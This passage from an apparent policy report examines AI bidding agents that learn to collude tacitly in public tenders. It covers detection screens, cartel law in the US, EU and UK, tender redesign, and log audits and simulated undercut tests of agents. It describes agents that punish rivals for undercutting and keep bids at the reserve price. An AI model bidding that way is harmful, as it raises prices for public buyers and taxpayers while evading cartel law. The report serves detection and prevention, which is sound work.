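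The researchers should also add independent bidders to the colluding markets one at a time. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* added simulated competitive bids to tenders rigged by human cartels and measured how quickly the signal of collusion faded. The same test with AI suppliers would show whether screens for groups of bidders can still detect two colluding programs when three or four other firms bid.

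The most informative comparison is between markets with silent collusion and markets with shared cost software. If a screen flagged most of the colluding markets but only about 5% of those with shared software, authorities would have good reason to try it on real tenders. If it flagged both equally often, it would be detecting similar bids whatever their cause. A screen that uses only bids probably couldn't distinguish suppliers that retaliate from those that don't, unless a supplier undercut the others during the period.

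Researchers would next have to study real tenders, because simulated suppliers may bid more regularly than firms with breakdowns, holidays and half-finished jobs. Eschenbaum linked Australian batteries to their software providers by hand. A similar list for suppliers of road salt or school milk, including when they adopted the software, would let researchers check whether the same patterns appear in actual bids.

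## What can authorities and buyers do if no one agreed to anything?

Competition authorities can do little under present cartel law if suppliers' agents each learn on their own to bid high, because the law requires an agreement or at least some contact between the suppliers. Buyers have more freedom, since a city can change its next tender without proving that anyone broke the law. However, some changes that would hinder a human cartel may have no effect on learning agents, or may even help them keep bids high.

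### Why high bids alone do not break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppliers can break it without signing anything, but only if they had what courts call a "meeting of minds". A plaintiff who shows only that suppliers bid alike needs further evidence that they agreed. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel-pricing software, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit listed three common kinds of such evidence: a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as rivals exchanging assurances.

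Suppose two salt suppliers tie at the reserve price in fifty tenders. Both have a motive, since high bids are profitable. Both also acted against their short-term interest, because either could have earned more by undercutting the other, and the lower-bid test might prove this. But the Third Circuit notes that in a market with few sellers, such evidence may show only that the firms watch each other and hesitate to start a price war, which is lawful tacit collusion. The screen most likely to detect tacit collusion therefore produces evidence that American courts discount.

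A plaintiff also needs evidence early. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007) concerned telecommunications companies that had behaved alike. According to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Decision Raises Standard for Pleading Conspiracy Cases*, the court required a complaint to contain enough facts to suggest an agreement and to create a reasonable expectation that discovery will reveal evidence of one. Discovery is when the parties must hand over documents. A city suing its suppliers would want their agents' prompts and logs, but it cannot demand them through discovery until it has plausibly alleged an agreement. Chassang and Kawai cite this ruling to explain why suspicious bids alone are often not grounds for legal action.

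European Union law also prohibits "concerted practices", which fall short of an agreement. Heinemann and Gebicka quote a definition in which firms knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. The line between concerted practices and lawful behaviour is blurred, because a firm is allowed to observe its competitors and respond to what it sees.

In the Eturas case, the EU's Court of Justice considered a shared online travel-booking system whose administrator had sent travel agencies messages about pricing and built in technical rules that affected the prices they could display. Cooley's *European Court Provides Guidance on Application of Antitrust Rules to IT Platforms* (2016) explains that a court could infer an agency's participation if the agency knew of the messages. The agency could rebut this by showing that it had not read them, had publicly distanced itself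 or had systematically overridden the rules. A commentary, *The E-turas case*, adds that the agencies' later conduct had to result from the coordination. A supplier whose agent learned from published bids has received no such message, so it had no common plan to accept or reject.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a market that works badly and order changes without finding that firms made an agreement or broke the law. In 2014, after concluding that the largest cement producers were coordinating, its predecessor ordered one of them to sell a plant and restricted the publication of market data. An authority could use a similar order to change what suppliers learn after a tender, although a full market investigation would be a slow and expensive way to deal with one city's salt contract.

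### What enforcers were pursuing in 2026

In *Old Crime, New Code* (May 2026), Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, told competition lawyers that the department would treat software like any other means of collusion. The important question is whether competitors took part in a system knowing that it would use their private data to set one another's prices. Glad applied this reasoning to language models too. Most providers train on customers' inputs by default, so rivals that knowingly gave a model their confidential figures could make it the centre of a conspiracy.

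Glad placed intent in the human decision to contribute to a system and rely on it, and warned companies that "the model did it" is no defence. But Glad also accepted that Section 1 requires a meeting of minds, so this reasoning would cover a manager who told an agent to coordinate with a rival's agent, but not one who told an agent to maximise profit and later found it bidding the reserve price.

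The department's best-known settlement, with RealPage, follows the same principle. RealPage makes software that recommends rents to landlords. Under a consent judgment from November 2025, the company may use only rental data at least twelve months old, may not report prices for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. Glad stressed that the judgment does not ban algorithmic pricing. According to Morrison Foerster, by the third quarter of 2026 the department had reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord, and a federal court had allowed several states to continue their own case against RealPage and three landlords.

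Private lawsuits also depend mainly on shared data. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the casino ruling as the first in which a federal appeals court let an algorithmic price-fixing claim proceed. Less than a year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels. Holland & Knight (2026) see a consensus emerging among the courts that claims can survive if rivals allegedly pooled private information through the software, and fail if they did not.

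The Third Circuit had to assume that the allegations were true, including that every hotel continuously supplied private room data and that hotels accepted 90% of the recommended prices. The court distinguished this from firms that separately use the same spreadsheet or forecasting program. Morrison Foerster reports that Glad said in September that a criminal case would require proof of an agreement beyond reasonable doubt. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* notes that no court has yet tested criminal liability for using a pricing algorithm. The one earlier criminal case that involved such software, in 2015, ended in a plea deal.

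California has gone furthest among the states. Its *AB 325* (2025) defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. Since January 2026, it has been illegal in the state to use one as part of a conspiracy or to coerce anyone into adopting the price it recommends. The act also makes it easier to sue, because a plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

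An earlier draft of the California act would have gone much further, prohibiting firms from using a common algorithm if they knew, or should have known, that others used it for similar products, according to a California Assembly analysis. Two suppliers using the same bidding software could have broken that rule without any contact, but the legislature dropped it. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) notes that the final act does not expressly exempt public data, so software that uses published bids may count as a common algorithm. The act does not cover a firm's own algorithm running only on its own data.

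Other American laws have little bearing on tenders. Baker McKenzie's *State antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing* (2025) reports that New York's law targets rent-setting tools, and Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* reports that Connecticut's and New Jersey's rules on competitor data also concern housing. A federal bill would presume an agreement when firms share sensitive data through a pricing algorithm. It was still in committee in January 2026, according to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026).

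France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined AI agents in an opinion of July 2026, mainly because a few companies could come to control access to online services. The opinion's summary, *AI agents*, mentions algorithmic collusion as a risk that companies and institutions had raised. The risk could become real in online commerce if agents took part in price negotiations. The authority recommends applying existing law fully, trying non-binding measures before new rules, and leaving any new legislation to the EU. In Austria, the head of the competition authority warned in December of new dangers from AI and pointed to the American debate about price-fixing by agents, according to trend's *Neue Gefahr* (2026).

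The table applies these rules to two suppliers that both bid high.

| How the suppliers bid | US Section 1 | California's act | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents that learn from published bids | Not reached | Not reached | Probably not reached |
| The same software, with no pooled private data | Not reached on this alone | Only with a conspiracy or coercion | Probably not reached on this alone |
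| The same software, knowingly pooling private data | A claim can probably proceed | A claim can probably proceed | Probably reached |
| The software's provider tells both about a common pricing rule, and neither objects | Depends on other evidence | Reached if someone coerces them | Probably reached |

None of the rules that enforcers relied on in 2026 clearly covers a supplier whose agent acted alone (the first row). Whistleblower rewards do not help either, because an engineer who knew that an agent punished undercutting would have no conspiracy to report. The Justice Department's first reward, paid in January 2026, was $1 million for information about bid rigging in online used-vehicle auctions.

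### Prohibiting certain algorithms

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington argued that existing law does not cover programs that learn to collude on their own, and proposed prohibiting certain pricing algorithms themselves. Courts look for communication between people partly because they can't observe people's plans, but an authority can inspect a program, or feed it a series of rival prices and see how it responds. Researchers would first have to find properties that colluding programs have and competing ones lack. The law could then ban programs with those properties, whether or not anyone had intended to collude.

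The usual objection to banning suppliers from responding to rivals' price cuts is that the ban would prohibit ordinary competition, since firms may lawfully watch their rivals and adapt. A supplier that loses a tender and bids lower next time is doing what the buyer wants. In a tender with fixed costs, even a supplier that cares only about the next contract will bid slightly below a rival's reduced price.

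A narrower rule could prohibit responses to a rival's bid that current profit cannot explain. It would cover the Q-learning supplier in Tai's simulation that had learned to answer an undercut to 3/6 with a bid of 1/6, but not one that merely matched the cut. But the rule would in effect outlaw price wars, which give the buyer low prices while they last. It would also miss programs that keep prices high without threats. And a contractor could often defend a very low bid by saying that it had idle crews to pay.

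The regret audit of Hartline and colleagues avoids part of the problem, because a supplier passes if it adapts well to its rivals and fails if it habitually declines to undercut them when doing so would be profitable. The reply to Harrington is therefore convincing against a ban on reacting to rivals, but much less convincing against a ban on persistently failing to compete. The remaining difficulty is getting evidence of the supplier's costs, which the audit requires.

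### More bidders and larger contracts

Buyers can act without settling any of this. Chassang and Kawai recommend that a buyer who suspects coordination change the tender to make cooperation harder.

More bidders help even if nobody is colluding. In the earlier example with costs between 0 and 1, a third supplier lowers the competitive price from 0.67 to 0.50. But if two suppliers already bid the reserve price of 1, the newcomer's most profitable bid is just below theirs, so the price at first drops only to about 0.99. The larger saving comes when the other two react to losing by bidding lower.

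Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, study selling auctions in which the losing bids determine what the winners pay. They prove that if some bidders form a ring and the seller recruits as many honest bidders as the ring has members, the sale creates at least as much value on average as the original bidders could have produced without a ring. By this reasoning, a buyer who suspects two suppliers of colluding would want two more honest ones. The result is about the value created, though, so it does not guarantee a good price.

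Larger and rarer contracts make undercutting more tempting, because the winner gets more at once and any punishment comes later. At 10% interest, the city would have to make each contract last more than about 19 months to stop two suppliers with varying costs from keeping their bids identical. The contracts would have to be even longer if the suppliers were willing to punish undercutting with a fiercer price war. Rarer tenders also give a learning program less data, although a program trained in simulation needs few real tenders.

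The drawback is that small firms may be unable to take on large contracts. Suppose three suppliers bid for monthly salt deliveries and only two could handle a larger contract. If the larger contract is certain to restore competition, the city pays 0.67. With monthly tenders, it pays 0.50 if the suppliers compete and 1 if all three bid the reserve price. The larger contract is therefore cheaper on average only if the chance that the suppliers were colluding exceeds one in three.

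### Minimum prices and quality scores

A minimum price guarantee weakens the threat of a price war, and in Japanese towns, introducing one lowered winning bids in tenders that were probably rigged. Chassang and Kawai advise setting the minimum near the bottom of the range of past winning bids. It should be low enough not to push prices up by itself and high enough to limit how far bidders can cut prices to punish a rival.

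Their rule fails if suppliers have colluded perfectly. When every past winning bid equals the reserve price, the bottom of the range is also the reserve price, so a minimum set there would make the high price compulsory. Very patient suppliers are also hard to deter this way. In the simplest model, with two suppliers who have no costs, a yearly tender and 10% annual interest, the minimum has to exceed 90% of the reserve price before bidding high together stops being stable. With monthly tenders, it has to exceed 99%. The fall in Japanese prices suggests that many of those cartels were less stable than this, or that the guarantee worked mainly by attracting newcomers.

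The guarantee raises prices where suppliers do compete. In the two-supplier example, competitive bids are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. A minimum of 0.6 would affect 36% of tenders and raise the average price from 0.67 to about 0.69, if the suppliers otherwise bid as before. It would have no effect on a program whose high bids do not depend on threats.

Quality scoring also lowered prices in Japan, apparently because subjective scores left cartels unsure that their chosen winner would win. Suppliers that coordinate silently may have no chosen winner. If two of them tie at the reserve price, scoring could even help them, because it makes undercutting less rewarding. Suppose the reserve price is 1. When only price counts, a supplier that bids 0.95 against a rival's 1 always wins and earns 0.95, compared with 0.50 from sharing. If uncertain scores mean that the lower bid wins only 60% of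 the time, it earns 0.57, so the gain from undercutting falls from 0.45 to 0.07. The Japanese result is therefore good evidence for using scores against cartels that choose a winner, but weak evidence for using them against agents that tie.

### Using a detector to choose the winner

Kudva and colleagues go further and let a collusion detector influence who wins. Their design sells several identical items to bidders who each want one. A classifier labels each bidder as a likely colluder or not. The seller calculates a single price from the bids of those it trusts, offers the items to them first, and sells any left over to the suspects at the same price. If the labels are correct, nobody can gain by misstating what an item is worth to them. The model assumes an explicit ring whose members share information and pay one another.

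A city could try something similar with, say, five identical snow-clearing routes. It would set one price using only trusted suppliers' bids, so that suspects' bids could not affect it, and give suspects only the routes that the trusted suppliers did not take. This would not work if the city had a single contract and only two suppliers, both of them suspects, because it would have no trusted bid for setting the price.

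Kudva and colleagues also find that wrongly labelling honest bidders does more harm than missing colluders. This is a serious problem for procurement because, when 5% of contracts are rigged, about three in four flags from the European screening model would be false, even for cartels like those in its training data. If flagged suppliers were ranked last, most of the firms penalised would be innocent and would have good grounds to appeal. It is safer to respond to a flag by changing the tender, for instance by looking for bidders from another region, since a competitive supplier would then face only extra competition.

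### Should the buyer hide the losing bids?

There is conflicting evidence on whether to disclose bids. Theory and the record of human cartels support hiding losing bids, and language-model agents also charged more when they could see their rival's prices. But Q-learning bidders in the advertising simulation competed only when each was told which bids would have won. Similar information did not make Rawat's programs more competitive, so the benefit of disclosing it is uncertain.

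A buyer might try to satisfy both sides by privately telling each supplier the highest bid that would have won. Suppose the bids are 100, 104 and 110. The winner would learn that any bid below 104 would have won, and each loser would learn that it had to bid below 100. Neither of the other suppliers would learn about the bid of 110. With only two suppliers, however, each knows its own bid and learns the other's almost exactly, so private feedback reveals about as much as publishing both bids.

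With more suppliers, private feedback still helps a ring catch cheats. In the Kumatori housing tender, the designated winner bid 630 million yen and the others were supposed to stay above 700 million. If one of them had secretly bid 650 million and lost, the winner would have learned of it from the buyer's message. The ring would not have known which member had cheated, but it could have punished all of them. Private feedback also doesn't guarantee competition between language models. The GPT-4 bidders in Fish and colleagues' auction received almost exactly this information, and one version of their instructions still led to prices well above the benchmark.

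Buyers often publish the winning bid, so every loser already knows what it had to beat. The private message then adds only how much more the winner could have charged. Human winners who learn this tend to ask for more next time. For Q-learning suppliers, the valuable correction goes to the loser, which can learn from the winning bid alone that its usual bid no longer earns anything.

A reasonable compromise is therefore to publish the winning bid but withhold the losing bids from all suppliers, including the winner. It is a compromise because the winning bid still reveals successful undercutting, which is all two suppliers need to know to keep sharing the work. No published experiment appears to have tested whether Q-learning bidders compete when only the losers learn a rival's bid.

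Delaying publication would weaken enforcement less than one might expect. Suppose n suppliers with zero costs share the work at the reserve price, and one can undercut the rest in T tenders before they find out. It then wins T contracts instead of its usual share, and high bids remain stable if

d^T ≥ 1 − 1/n

where d is the discount factor between tenders. RealPage has to wait twelve months before it may use rental data. If a city holding monthly tenders kept all its results secret for as long, T would be 12, and at 10% interest d^T would be 0.91. That is still enough patience for up to eleven suppliers. They would also notice sooner that they had stopped winning.

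Hiding bids from suppliers also hides them from the residents, journalists and researchers who use published bids to expose cartels and corrupt officials. The buyer should at least keep every bid for the competition authority, because nearly all the screens that might detect silent coordination need them. Glad lists retaining pre-award data among the investments of the department's Procurement Collusion Strike Force, which has trained more than 47,000 federal agents and compliance professionals and produced more than 85 convictions.

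### What a buyer could ask of suppliers that use AI

A buyer can make it a condition of the tender that suppliers keep their logs and show them to an auditor. A supplier that agrees must do so even if nobody can allege a conspiracy. Since November 2024, the Justice Department has asked companies under criminal investigation about their AI tools. According to Glad, its questions include whether a company assesses the tools' antitrust risks and involves compliance staff when it introduces them. There appear to be no published estimates of what broader duties would cost, so the figures below are only rough.

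The easiest duty for suppliers to meet is to declare which tool chose or recommended the bid, who provides it and when they began using it. This would take a few minutes per tender and give authorities adoption dates and shared providers, which bid records do not reveal. But a shared provider would be weak evidence of collusion by itself. The Autorité de la concurrence finds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hold more than 84% of the market for AI agents. Even if the three split that share equally, two suppliers choosing independently in proportion to market shares would pick the same company nearly a quarter of the time.

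The declaration should therefore name the exact model and whoever configured it, and the form has to distinguish software that sets prices from a chatbot that corrects grammar. The buyer should also keep the answers confidential, because two suppliers that learned they were running the same model could predict each other's bids better and might have less reason to switch models. A declaration would not show whether an agent retaliates, and a supplier could lie on it. However, a false statement to a public buyer is usually easier to prove than collusion.

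Storing logs would be easier than keeping them confidential. For a language model, the log would include the instructions, the model version, the data it received, its notes, its reply and any change a person made to the bid. At 50 kilobytes per bid, a supplier that bid every working day would produce about 12 megabytes a year. The logs would reveal the supplier's costs, which it would not want the buyer or its rivals to see, so an independent auditor should hold them.

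Logs would show if a sales manager told the agent to follow a rival's price, or if private competitor data got into the prompt. Glad expects automated bidding to leave investigators more evidence than paper notes did. Logs are less reliable for explaining why an agent bid high, since some models write about price wars but never retaliate. Rerunning an old decision may not explain the bid either, because the model may answer differently, and the provider may have withdrawn the version that made the bid.

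Testing agents before use would come closest to detecting tacit collusion. The supplier's agent would bid in simulated tenders, and the tester would force an undercut in a copy of each market and watch the response. A test with 100 markets, two agents in each, 40 tenders before the undercut, and 20 afterwards in both the original and the copy would require 16,000 bids, or $800 at five cents a bid. Building a realistic simulation would cost far more, so the buyer or the competition authority should provide a standard one for all suppliers. A supplier that designed its own test could also choose a market in which its agent behaved well.

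The test would detect agents that punish undercutting, and a regret calculation on the same bids would detect those that merely fail to compete. The test could miss an agent that colludes only with particular rivals. A supplier would have to repeat it whenever the supplier changed its prompt or model, because a small change in the prompt's wording can change how an agent bids.

These duties could raise prices in small tenders. If testing and paperwork cost a firm €5,000 for a single €100,000 salt contract, it would have to add 5% to its bid, not much less than the 6.5% that collusion added to the price of Ohio's school milk. Some firms would stop bidding, and in the earlier example, losing one of three suppliers raises the competitive price by a third. A buyer could ask every supplier for a declaration but require logs and tests only from those that let software set their prices in large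 or frequent tenders. If an agent failed the test, the supplier could adjust it or have a person set the bid, and nobody would need to decide whether anyone had broken the law.
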